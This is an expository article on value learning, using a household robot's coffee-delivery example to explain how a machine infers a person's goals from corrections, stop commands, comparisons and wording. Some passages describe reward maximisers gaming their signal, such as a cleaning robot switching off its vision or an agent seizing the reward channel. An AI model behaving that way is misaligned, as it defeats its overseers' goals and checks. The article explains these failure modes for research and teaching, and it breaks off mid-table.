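# How a robot can infer what people want from their instructions, rewards and timing

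## The unknown utility function and why it is not written out in full

Value learning is the study of how a machine can work out what a person wants when nobody has written the person's goals down in full. The evidence may be an instruction, a reward, a correction or a choice the person makes. The subject draws on robotics, machine learning, economics and decision theory. Most of the work in it assumes that a person's goals amount to a function the machine does not know, and that what the person says and does is data about that function.

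Suppose Ana tells her household robot, "Bring me a coffee." The robot can cross the living-room carpet, go through the hall past a sleeping child, or take a slow detour that avoids both. Ana has not said which route to take. She may care only about speed, she may hate wet wheel marks on the carpet, or she may mainly want quiet near the child.

### Basic definitions

A *state* is a description of the world at one moment, such as where the robot is, where the cup is and whether the child is asleep. An *action* is something the robot can do in a state. A *trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions, such as one route from the kitchen to Ana. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state, even states the robot never reaches.

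A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much a person wants them. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines it as a function that assigns a real number to each history of states, and places it outside the machine. It sets the problem that the designer has to solve, and the machine may or may not contain a copy of it. Roboticists usually break the score into smaller pieces. A *reward function* r(s, a) gives a number for each state s and action a, and the score of a whole trajectory is the sum

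r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences, use "reward" and "utility" for the same function. The choice of word makes no material difference, according to *What is ambitious value learning?*, so long as the function can depend on history. A *reward signal* is a different thing altogether: a number or a good/bad mark that the robot actually receives, from a sensor or from a person pressing a button.

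Call Ana's three possible utility functions "fast", "careful" and "quiet", and give them some invented numbers.

| What Ana wants | Prior probability | Over the carpet | Through the hall | Slow detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast: speed only | 1/3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| careful: no wet wheels on the carpet | 1/3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| quiet: no noise near the child | 1/3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The *prior* is the probability that the robot gives each function before it sees any evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of a piece of evidence on the supposition that a particular function is Ana's. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1, gives the *posterior*, the robot's probabilities after the evidence:

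P(U | evidence) = P(evidence | U) P(U) ÷ Σ P(evidence | U′) P(U′)

with the sum running over all the candidate functions U′.

Under the prior, the carpet has an expected reward of (3 + 0 + 3)/3 = 2, the hall 4/3 and the detour 1, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the carpet and gets a reward of 0 if Ana is careful. Suppose that yesterday the robot's camera recorded Ana scrubbing a wheel mark off the carpet, and that this had probability 0.6 if she is careful and 0.2 under each of the other two functions. The posterior is then 0.6 for careful and 0.2 each for fast and quiet. The carpet's expected reward drops to 1.2, the hall's rises to 1.6, and the robot goes through the hall.

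### Why a complete specification fails

The robot would not have to infer the utility function if Ana or the manufacturer could write it down in full. They could do that for three routes and three concerns, but a house is harder. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that the designer has to specify both what the robot should do and what it should not do on the way, and the second list could go on indefinitely. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. The robot will probably knock over the vase. The designer can add a penalty for that, but would then need penalties for damaging the electrical sockets, the walls and whatever else is in the room. Amodei, Olah and colleagues argue that an objective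 about one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest, and that a robot with that objective may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

A robot's indifference to something people value is often harmless when the robot has few options, but it can cause trouble when the robot optimises. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that a system optimising a function of some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem to this effect. In its model, a person wants more of each of L attributes, but limited resources force trade-offs. The designer gives the robot a *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the person's real utility function that includes only some of the attributes.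 If the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an included attribute, which would raise the proxy reward, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content-recommendation system with four attributes (advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being), whose squares may sum to at most 100. The designers reward only the first two, which are easier to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, optimizing this proxy gives about 7.1 to each rewarded attribute and nothing to the others, for a total utility of about 14.1, whereas an even split would give 20. As the system optimizes the proxy, true utility rises at first and falls only later, so early tests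 would look encouraging. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the loss has no limit. An attribute left out of the proxy must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the achievable states that reach it must form a closed and bounded set, so that unlimited gains in one attribute cannot make up for losses in another.

A proxy utility function can allow a catastrophe even when it is almost right. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies such functions in response to an objection it reports from the philosopher Neth (2026), that a proxy can be sensitive to every attribute and merely simpler than the real function. In the paper's example, a machine controls two railway switches, which gives four configurations. Its scores match the human ones for three of them (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4), but it gives 1.0 to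 the configuration in which two trains collide, which people score at 0. A strong optimiser picks the highest score, so it chooses the collision. When people regard no configuration as perfect, one wrong score is enough to allow this kind of catastrophe, however many configurations there are, and twenty switches have more than a million. The theorem establishes only that such a bad function exists within the permitted error, not how likely a designer is to choose it, and the accuracy requirement is looser when people rate many outcomes as perfect.

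Soares argues that the natural engineering response, patching the function after each surprise, fails for a related reason. When a patch closes one path to the unwanted maximum, the search finds a neighbouring one. Designers also cannot patch against solutions they have not imagined. Soares cites an experiment, published by Bird and Layzell in 2002, that used a genetic algorithm to evolve an oscillating circuit. The algorithm turned the printed tracks on the circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby machines, although nobody had thought of radio reception as part of the problem.

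Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, measure the difficulty of specifying a reward function in bits. A designer sends a message about the true reward function, and the agent builds its proxy from that message alone, so the message must contain at least as many bits of information about the true function as the proxy does. Under their conditions, a fixed objective that scores outcomes is safe for a sufficiently capable agent only if the message is impractically long. Their argument covers objectives learned from data as well as those written by hand, so learning a function once and then freezing it does not avoid the problem. However, the argument concerns extraordinarily competent agents, and they prove that limiting capability by the right amount yields good outcomes. A coffee robot with an incomplete objective will do only minor damage,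 such as spoiling a carpet.

### Two agents: reward as the goal and reward as evidence

If designers cannot write the function, they might have a person reward the robot as it acts and build the robot to collect as much reward as it can. Dewey (2011) rejected this plan in *Learning What to Value* because the resulting agent's goal is to maximise expected reward, whatever its designers meant the reward to stand for. Human goals are different, so a sufficiently intelligent agent of this type will often act against them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, and so can earn it by switching off its own vision. Making the robot more intelligent does not solve the problem, and Soares expects such a system to behave as intended only until it can gain decisive control over the channel that delivers the reward.

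Dewey's alternative is the *value learner*, an agent that holds a probability distribution over utility functions and treats its history as evidence about which one is right. In simplified notation, it chooses

the action a that maximises Σₕ P(h | past, a) × [ Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

where the terms are as follows.

- "past" is the record of everything the agent has done and observed so far.
- h is one complete history that continues this record up to some final step, and the outer sum runs over all such histories.
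- P(h | past, a) is the probability that h comes about if the agent takes action a now. This is an ordinary predictive model of the world.
- U is one candidate utility function from the pool, and the inner sum runs over the whole pool.
- U(h) is the score that this candidate gives to the history.
- P(U | h) is the probability that this candidate is the right one, given everything in h.

The reward maximiser has the same outer sum, but the total of the reward signals in h replaces the square bracket. This is the only difference between the two designs. A value learner can still use rewards. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a chess-playing agent starts out not knowing which positions are good. It treats each reward as evidence about the true utility function, while allowing that the observed reward may be corrupt.

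The last term, P(U | h), depends on the whole history, including observations the agent has not made yet. *value learners and wireheading*, a commentary on Dewey's paper, explains why with a drone that must deliver a sandwich either to a customer's home or to the customer's workplace. For a small cost the drone can find out where the customer is. Judged by its present probabilities, split evenly between the two addresses, finding out gains nothing, because flying to either place looks equally good. Only if the calculation uses the probabilities that the drone will have afterwards does the inquiry pay for itself. (The same dependence on future evidence can, if the designer handles it badly, give an agent a motive to bias what it learns, as Armstrong (2015) showed in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*.)

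The formula cannot be used in practice, since no computer can run through every possible future. It also needs care as a definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a well-known idealised reward maximiser, to utilities over histories. Some hypotheses in this setting predict only the beginning of a history and then stop, so Wyeth and Hutter have to decide what score an unfinished history should get.

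### What the formula leaves open

The commentary on Dewey points out that once someone has fixed P(U | h) for every U and h, the square bracket gives one number for each history, so it is itself a single utility function. Someone must still specify the goal, but now does so through the rule that connects evidence to goals. Dewey acknowledges this when he says that his agents can learn any initially unknown utility function provided that people give them "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. The formula does not supply that idea or fix how strongly any piece of evidence should count.

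The robot in Ana's house went through the hall because its designer gave scrubbing a probability of 0.6 under careful and 0.2 under each alternative. Had the designer chosen 0.4 and 0.3, the posterior for careful would be 0.4, the carpet would beat the hall by 1.8 to 1.4, and the robot would drive over the carpet that Ana had just cleaned. With these rewards, the hall wins only if scrubbing is more than twice as likely under careful as under each alternative. Whether it is that likely depends on Ana, and the robot can't find out through more computation. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* raised the more general worry that people must also write down the instruction to learn from a human, and can get it wrong like any other objective. The objection seems right, though a rule about how people reveal their wishes may still be easier to write than a list of all the wishes.

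Researchers have tried several kinds of evidence. One is the designer's own reward function, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes as something an agent could treat as evidence about the true one. The most developed approach is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function behind it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds good behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour is optimal and derived algorithms for recovering rewards from it. In the version outlined in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), the designer writes a reward function with adjustable parameters, and the algorithm adjusts them until the function best explains a set of expert trajectories. The robot should not then adopt the person's reward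 as its own. As Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) remark in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot that learns that someone wants coffee in the morning should not itself want coffee. Rawat and Rust describe an application to 110 million Google Maps trips that inferred how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. But many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy and addressed it with a heuristic that prefers rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Ana's table contains a small example. If she carries her own cup across the carpet, the robot can rule out careful, but fast and quiet both give that route their top score of 3, so it cannot tell from her walk which of them she has in mind.

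## Treating every signal as an approximately rational choice

The designer of Ana's robot picked the likelihoods for her scrubbing by hand. A robot that interprets pushes, instructions, stop buttons and demonstrations needs a more systematic way to set likelihoods. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) proposes one method for all of these signals. The robot treats whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and assumes that people tend to choose options that lead to a higher reward.

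### Options, grounding and noise

The *choice set* C contains everything the person could have done, including what they did. In a comparison the set is explicit, because the robot shows them two trajectories and asks for the better one. More often it is implicit. Someone who presses an off button could have left it alone, and someone who demonstrates a route could have demonstrated any other.

A reward function scores trajectories, so it can't directly score a sentence or a button press. The *grounding function* ψ maps each option to a trajectory, or to a probability distribution over trajectories, which the reward function can score.

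The person's choice among the options is noisy. In the *Boltzmann-rational* model, the probability of choosing option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

where r(ψ(c)) is the total reward of the trajectory that c stands for, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. If ψ(c) is a distribution, the expected reward replaces the total. The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows the probability piles up on the best one.

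| Signal | What the person could have chosen | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | any trajectory | that trajectory |
| Comparison | either of the two trajectories on show | that trajectory |
| Correction | any push on the robot | the planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Stop command | stop, or do nothing | the path so far and then standing still, or the whole planned path |
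| Instruction | any instruction the robot can interpret | all trajectories that fit the words, with equal probability |
| Proxy reward | any reward function the designer might have written | what the robot does in its training environments when it optimises that function |

Economists and psychologists have long used the exponential form to describe human choices. Jeon and colleagues also derive it from the idea that people *satisfice*, meaning they settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose the robot knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount ε. Of the many probability distributions over the options with that shortfall, the Boltzmann distribution has the most entropy, which means it builds in no further assumption. A smaller ε corresponds to a larger β. If Ana is fast and β = 1, for example, her choices among the three routes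 earn an average reward of 2.58 against a best possible 3, so ε = 0.42. The derivation makes the formula a sensible default for a robot that knows little about someone's mistakes, but it gives no evidence that people really make mistakes in this pattern.

Some signals fit the recipe more easily than others. Jeon and colleagues had to alter earlier methods slightly to include stop commands and praise. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) points out a practical difficulty with demonstrations. The set of possible trajectories is huge and may be infinite, so the robot cannot simply add up every term in the denominator. A demonstrator also cannot choose a whole trajectory in advance if the wheels can slip. Many methods therefore apply the formula to one action at a time, scoring each action by its own reward plus the reward the person can expect afterwards.

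Another worry is that Ana may know the robot is learning from her and choose her signals to teach it, rather than choosing the trajectory she likes best. In *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals*, Milli (2022) studied people who teach this way and found that a robot still infers their goals well when it treats them as ordinary reward-seekers. Milli also proved that, when the person and the robot share a payoff, assuming the person is an ordinary reward-seeker is more robust than assuming the person is teaching.

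### One correction in Ana's house

The robot sets off across the carpet with the coffee, and Ana redirects it to the hall. Leave yesterday's scrubbing aside, so that fast, careful and quiet each start at 1/3, and take the three routes as her options with β = 1. A fast Ana would score the routes 3, 2 and 1, so the probability that she picks the hall is

e² ÷ (e³ + e² + e¹) = 7.39 ÷ 30.19 = 0.245

The same calculation gives 0.665 if she is careful and 0.042 if she is quiet. Since the priors are equal, dividing each likelihood by the sum of all the likelihoods, 0.952, gives the posterior.

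| What Ana wants | Prior | Probability of choosing the hall | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.257 |
| careful | 0.333 | 0.665 | 0.699 |
| quiet | 0.333 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

The hall now has an expected reward of 1.91, the detour 1 and the carpet 0.90, so the robot will take the hall next time without being pushed. A robot that only obeyed the correction would start across the carpet again.

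The robot can combine signals of different kinds by multiplying their likelihoods, provided that each signal depends only on the reward function and not on the other signals. If the robot starts from the beliefs it formed after the scrubbing (0.6 for careful and 0.2 for each of the others), the same correction raises the probability of careful to 0.874.

The robot's inference depends on the choice set, which it has to guess whenever the set is implicit. Suppose a chair was blocking the carpet and Ana could see it. Her real options were the hall and the detour, and both a fast and a careful Ana would then choose the hall with probability 0.731. The correct posterior is 0.422 for fast, 0.422 for careful and 0.155 for quiet. A robot that failed to notice the chair would put 0.699 on careful, although Ana's choice had nothing to do with the carpet. Jeon and colleagues note that implicit options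 let a person choose from a set far too large to display, but that the robot may assume the wrong set.

### How little one signal carries

Entropy, −Σ p log₂ p summed over the candidate functions, measures the robot's uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Ana's correction reduced the robot's uncertainty about her by about half a bit, from log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits to 1.06. There is still a 30 per cent chance that she is not careful at all.

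The answer to a two-way comparison gives at most one bit on average, because it has only two possible values. It gives a full bit only if the robot thinks both answers equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If the robot asked Ana to choose between the carpet and the hall, her answer at β = 1 would give 0.42 bits on average. Even with perfect answers, one comparison could not settle which of three equally likely functions is hers.

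Three candidates is also a very short list. Identifying one of a million equally likely reward functions takes about 20 bits of information, so the robot needs at least twenty comparisons. Ten comparisons have only 1,024 possible patterns of answers, so on average about a thousand or more of the million candidates will fit the pattern the robot receives, and whichever one it acts on could easily be wrong.

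Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, measured how many possible goals remain after different kinds of feedback. Their reward function is a weighted sum of features of the world, and the learner has to find the weights. They assumed a perfectly rational teacher, so each signal is a hard constraint, and the learner discards every set of weights that ranks the rejected trajectory above the chosen one. In a small grid world with two features, they drew a hundred random sets of signals for each set size from one to twenty and computed the share of possible weights that remained.

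One demonstration left only a narrow wedge of possible weights, because it shows that the chosen action was at least as good as every alternative at each step. Each comparison adds only one constraint, and it took fifteen to twenty of them to approach the same precision. Corrections and stop commands still left wide regions after twenty. A stop command compares a path only with its own continuation, so repeated stops keep testing the same few features, while corrections always compare routes from the same starting point. With unlimited feedback, however, comparisons narrow the weights most, since demonstrations show the best routes but not how the inferior ones rank. Real people make mistakes, so twenty signals from them would rule out fewer goals than twenty did in these experiments.

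### What β changes

The value of β that the robot assumes strongly affects how much one signal changes its beliefs about what the person wants. Here is the same redirection to the hall under different values of β.

| β | fast | careful | quiet | Uncertainty left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.322 | 0.531 | 0.147 | 1.42 |
| 1 | 0.257 | 0.699 | 0.044 | 1.06 |
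| 3 | 0.047 | 0.952 | under 0.001 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.993 | under 0.001 | 0.06 |

With these rewards, the correction multiplies the odds of careful against fast by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 5. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every number in Ana's reward table would have the same effect as doubling β.

Now suppose Ana is fast and sent the robot to the hall by mistake. A person with a true β of 1 does this about one time in four. A robot that assumes β = 1 still assigns a probability of 0.257 to Ana being fast afterwards, so it has reason to remain cautious. A robot that assumes β = 5 almost rules out that she is fast because of one mistake.

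Much of the earlier work had left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one fixed value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring β separately for each kind helps. Their main simulations used a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours, with an unknown reward function giving each colour a value. The learner considered 1,000 candidate functions. In a calibration phase, the simulated person pursued four known reward functions and gave five pieces of feedback on each, and the researchers fitted β to this feedback. The learner then inferred an unknown function from five new pieces of feedback. The researchers compared learners that used the fitted β, a default of 1, and the true value (the "oracle"). They scored each learner by regret, which is 0 for a policy as good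 as the best one and 1 for a policy no better than random movement.

When the simulated person was very noisy, the fitted β gave far lower regret than the default and nearly matched the oracle for demonstrations, comparisons and stop commands. When the person was more reliable than the default β implied, using the default barely worsened the robot's behaviour, although the inferred tile values were less accurate. Overestimating β was therefore much more harmful than underestimating it, and Ghosal and colleagues advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

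A short proof partly explains this. If a person picks an option worse than the best by an amount d, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most e^(−βd), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. A high β also concentrates the posterior on fewer reward functions, which makes the robot confident about its mistakes.

A companion result is false in general. It states that if the person never errs, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any β, but the proof leaves out the denominator of the choice formula. Suppose Ana's true reward function is fast and she sends the robot over the carpet. This is her best choice, yet at β = 1 its likelihood is 0.665 under fast and 0.844 under quiet. Favouring quiet does no harm while the carpet is open, because both reward functions rank the carpet first. If a chair later blocked the carpet, though, the robot would take the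 detour, with an expected reward of 1 against 0.94 for the hall, when Ana would want the hall. Setting β too low is safer than setting it too high, but it can still lead the robot to choose the wrong route.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases, which no value of β describes exactly. For demonstrators who were both short-sighted and overly drawn to the most intense moments, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 with an exact model of the biases. Fitting β did not help with over-optimistic demonstrators.

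In the small human study, seven people aged 21 to 58 each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions shown on the screen. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made demonstrating hard by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the player did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. For each reward function, they fitted β on the other four and then tested the inference on that one.

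Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no clear difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the robot could choose which of the two to ask for (p = 0.0001), because β then also determined the questions. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so the p-values warrant some caution. The calibration would also be awkward at home, because it involves counting the mistakes people make while pursuing a preference they were assigned, such as valuing blue tiles for five minutes. Nobody can assign Ana a new preference in her daily life.

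The noise level also affects which signals are most useful. Jeon and colleagues found in simulation that demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons were better for fine-tuning. Ghosal and colleagues found that if the person is noisy enough, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations from the start, even when both have the same β. A noisy demonstrator can choose anything and will often choose something uninformative, whereas a comparison can limit the choice to two options that differ in a useful way.

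Later experiments also suggest that overestimating β hurts the learner. In *MAVRL*, Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) trained a learner on simulated demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop commands. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random and 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward. On one grid, a learner that had only a demonstration fell from 95.0 to 9.9 when the demonstrator had a β of 0.1 and the learner assumed 10. Adding the other three kinds of feedback raised the score under the same error to 50. When the learner overrated comparisons instead, its score fell from 80 to 20 with comparisons alone, but was 90 with all four kinds of feedback. These are averages of ten runs with standard errors of 10 to 17 points, so the drops are clear but their exact sizes are uncertain. Other kinds of feedback can evidently make up for one overrated source, though less well when that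 source is demonstrations.

With few demonstrations, a learner may do best with a β below the true one, as *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in grid worlds. A single β per person may also be too coarse. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns reward functions learned from people's comparisons of AI outputs, adjusts β for each comparison according to its likely reliability.

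### The kind of feedback as evidence

If the robot accepts several kinds of feedback, Ana also has to choose which kind to give. Jeon and colleagues call this the *meta-choice* and argue that it is also evidence of what she wants. Milli gives the example of a person who may switch a robot off at once if it is about to do something disastrous, but try to correct a less serious fault. A robot that considers only the stop command learns that standing still was better than carrying on. If it also knows that the person could have corrected it, it can infer that no available correction looked good enough.

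The model applies the Boltzmann formula twice. The person first picks a kind of feedback, with probability proportional to exp(β₀ × the expected reward from using that kind), and then picks a signal of that kind. The coefficient β₀ measures how well the person chooses between kinds. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the likelihood of the signal. Simply multiplying the likelihoods of separate signals, as in Ana's case above, leaves out the person's choice of which kind of feedback to give.

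Jeon and colleagues tested this on simulated people who supervised an agent crossing a grid with lava. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so stopping the agent was the best choice. The learner that took account of the lack of a correction became more certain that lava was bad. In another layout, correcting the agent was better than stopping it, and the learner could infer from the unused off button that reaching the goal mattered. In both layouts, this learner had lower regret on new grids than one that ignored the meta-choice, and its advantage grew with β₀.

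When the simulated people picked the kind of feedback at random, a learner that assumed they had picked it sensibly ended up with badly distorted beliefs and higher regret. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer to drop this assumption for people who choose poorly between kinds of feedback.

Another reason for caution is that people may choose a form of feedback because it is convenient. If Ana is on the sofa with the off button beside her and the robot is across the room, she may press the button because she does not want to get up. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports an earlier finding that people usually prefer to re-rank a robot's proposals when it has many possible actions, but to adjust its trajectory when the task is complex, so their choice depends partly on the task and the interface. Jeon and colleagues note that the model could include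 the person's effort, but they did not test this.

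## What an instruction reveals about the reasons behind it

When Ana says "Go through the hall", the robot can simply carry out the instruction. Researchers call this *instruction following*, in which a program maps words to actions in the current situation. But tomorrow Ana may want her coffee upstairs, where there is no hall. To choose a route there, the robot needs some idea of why she preferred the hall.

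Jeon and colleagues' method treats "Go through the hall" the same as a push towards the hall, because it counts only the route as evidence. Wording can also show what someone wants. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a particular flight that is expensive and run by JetBlue. She could ask for "the JetBlue flight" or "the expensive flight" and get the same seat. If she asks for the JetBlue flight, the airline probably matters to her, and she may still prefer cheap flights when everything else is equal.

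### Working back from words to preferences

Lin and colleagues built a listener program that assumes a speaker has two purposes: to get the right option now, and to convey preferences that will help the listener later. Let θ be the speaker's reward function, M the set of options on offer, ξ one of those options and u the words the speaker uses. The probability of the words is

speaker(u | θ, M) = α × action(u | θ, M) + (1 − α) × description(u | θ)

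and the first term breaks down further:

action(u | θ, M) = Σ refer(u | ξ, M) × choose(ξ | θ, M)

with the sum running over all the options.

- choose(ξ | θ, M) is the Boltzmann formula again, the probability that someone with reward function θ has option ξ in mind.
- refer(u | ξ, M) is the probability of using the words u to ask for ξ. It is proportional to the probability that an ordinary instruction-following program would pick ξ on receiving u.
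- description(u | θ) is the probability that someone with reward function θ would describe their preferences in the words u. M does not appear here, because a person's general likes should hold whatever is on offer.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the speaker's "nearsightedness". At 1 the speaker cares only about the present choice, and at 0 only about describing their preferences.

The listener then applies Bayes' rule, and the posterior after one utterance serves as the prior for the next.

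Setting α to 1 gives the older two-step approach, which first works out which action the instruction refers to and then applies inverse reinforcement learning to that action. Setting α to 0 gives a listener that uses the wording and ignores the options. Lin and colleagues compared both with a listener that used α = 0.5.

### The flight-booking game

The test randomly paired workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. One played a customer with a secret reward function, a set of eight weights on features such as airline, price and number of stops. The other played an assistant. In the first round, both saw three flights, and the customer described the one they wanted. Each later round had three new flights, and the assistant could either book one or ask for another description. A correct booking earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost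 20, so customers had reason to teach the assistant preferences it could use in later rounds.

The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some only pick out a flight ("i like the flight that is $64"), and others list likes and dislikes at length. Many, such as "one stop that is short", do a little of both.

Lin and colleagues ran each listener on the 91 games with the highest scores. After each utterance, they used the listener's average estimate of the weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 random sets of three new flights, and counted how often that flight was the best under the true weights. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The two-step listener was right 52.8 per cent of the time, the wording-only listener 57.8 per cent and the combined listener 59.1 per cent. A program that knew three of the eight weights exactly, and nothing about the other five,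 was right 60.2 per cent of the time.

Most of the gain over the two-step listener therefore came from treating the wording as evidence. The actions added only 1.3 points on average, but they accounted for more of the gain as the game went on. After five or more utterances, the combined listener had a clear advantage over the wording-only one. Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences first and then repeat them, while each new choice of flight gave some information about every feature.

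A listener that always used the better of the two methods for each utterance would have reached 62.9 per cent, so there was room for improvement. The task is hard because "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may express a general liking for JetBlue or may just be the shortest way to identify a flight. The results may overstate how well the method works, since they come from the pairs who communicated best. However, the experimenters drew the customers' preferences at random, so the listener could not use the ordinary expectation that people like low prices.

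### When to instruct and when to describe

A speaker who wants to be helpful has to decide what to say. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) studied this decision in a *contextual bandit*, a series of choices in which no choice affects later options. Their example is mushroom foraging. Each of the nine kinds of mushroom has a colour and a pattern, and its reward is the sum of the values of these two features. Each patch offers three kinds, which makes 84 possible patches.

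The speaker can give an *instruction*, which names a mushroom, or a *description*, which gives the value of one feature, such as "blue is −2". A literal listener follows an instruction if the named mushroom is in the patch, and otherwise picks at random. If given a description, the listener rules out every reward function that conflicts with it and chooses according to the reward functions that remain.

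The speaker knows the present patch and has to think about later ones as well. The value of an utterance is

(1/H) × present + (1 − 1/H) × future

where "present" is the reward the listener can expect in this patch, "future" is its average reward over all possible patches, and H is the *horizon*, the number of choices that the listener will make on the strength of this one utterance. A guide who stays at the forager's side has H = 1. A long horizon means that the forager has a lot of autonomy.

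In simulations, instructions worked best at a horizon of one (H = 1), where they earned the highest possible average reward of 1.75. Descriptions came close because one feature is often enough to single out the best of three mushrooms, but they would fall further behind if each patch held more kinds of mushroom. At longer horizons descriptions earned more, and speakers who could use both kinds of utterance soon stopped giving instructions as the horizon grew. In one patch, the simulated speaker directed the listener to the spotted red mushroom at the shortest horizon. At longer horizons it warned against blue mushrooms instead, and at still longer ones it described green, a feature that made no difference in that patch but mattered most elsewhere.

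A listener can exploit this pattern. A speaker who gives an instruction probably has a short horizon, so the listener should be cautious about applying it elsewhere, while a description suggests that the speaker has later choices in mind. Sumers and colleagues built a listener that infers the horizon and the reward function together:

P(w | s, u) ∝ Σ P(u | w, s, H) P(H) P(w)

where w is the set of feature values, s is the present patch and the sum runs over the possible horizons. Assuming a horizon instead can be costly. In the simulations of *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), an earlier paper by the same group, a listener that assumed a longer horizon than the speaker had in mind generalised too much and did worse than the literal listener.

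In the experiment, 99 people played guides and each advised 28 tourists, sending 2,772 messages in total. Each tourist would visit one patch that the guide could see and zero, one or three that the guide could not, so the horizon (H), the number of patches visited, was 1, 2 or 4. The guides chose instructions or descriptions from menus. As the theory predicts, they favoured instructions at H = 1 and descriptions at the longer horizons, and 96 of the 99 used both.

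Sumers and colleagues then gave the messages to different listeners and measured the average reward that each would earn in future patches.

| Listener | Average future reward |
|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Assumes H = 1 | 0.83 |
| Assumes H = 4 | 0.91 |
| Knows the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Infers the horizon | 0.94 |

Oddly, inferring the horizon beat knowing it, though only by a hundredth of a point. Sumers and colleagues attribute this to the guides, who did not follow the theory exactly even when the experiment fixed their horizon. For example, the theory predicts that guides will exaggerate, calling spots +2 when they are worth +1, because this steers a literal listener more firmly, but the guides usually told the truth. Most of the gain over the literal listener came from instructions, which are of little use to a literal listener once the named mushroom is out of sight. The best listener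 earned only about half of what perfect choices would earn, which is reasonable after a single message about one mushroom or one feature.

### Two sentences from Ana

Ana's reward table fits the same scheme. Each route earns points for speed, but loses 3 points for wet wheels on a carpet if she is careful, or 2 points for noise near the child if she is quiet. We can add a study upstairs, away from the child, where the robot can either cross a carpet or go a long way round. Crossing is worth 3 if Ana is fast or quiet and 0 if she is careful, and the long way is worth 0.5 in every case.

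Ana says, "Go through the hall." The sentence names exactly one route, so at β = 1 it has the same effect on the robot's beliefs as the push in the earlier example. Then she adds, "I just cleaned the carpet." Suppose she would say this with probability 0.6 if she is careful and 0.05 otherwise. The second probability isn't zero because people sometimes mention housework for no particular reason. In the formula of Lin and colleagues, the first sentence belongs entirely to the action term and the second entirely to the description term, so α cancels out.

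| What Ana has said | fast | careful | quiet | Expected reward of crossing the study carpet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
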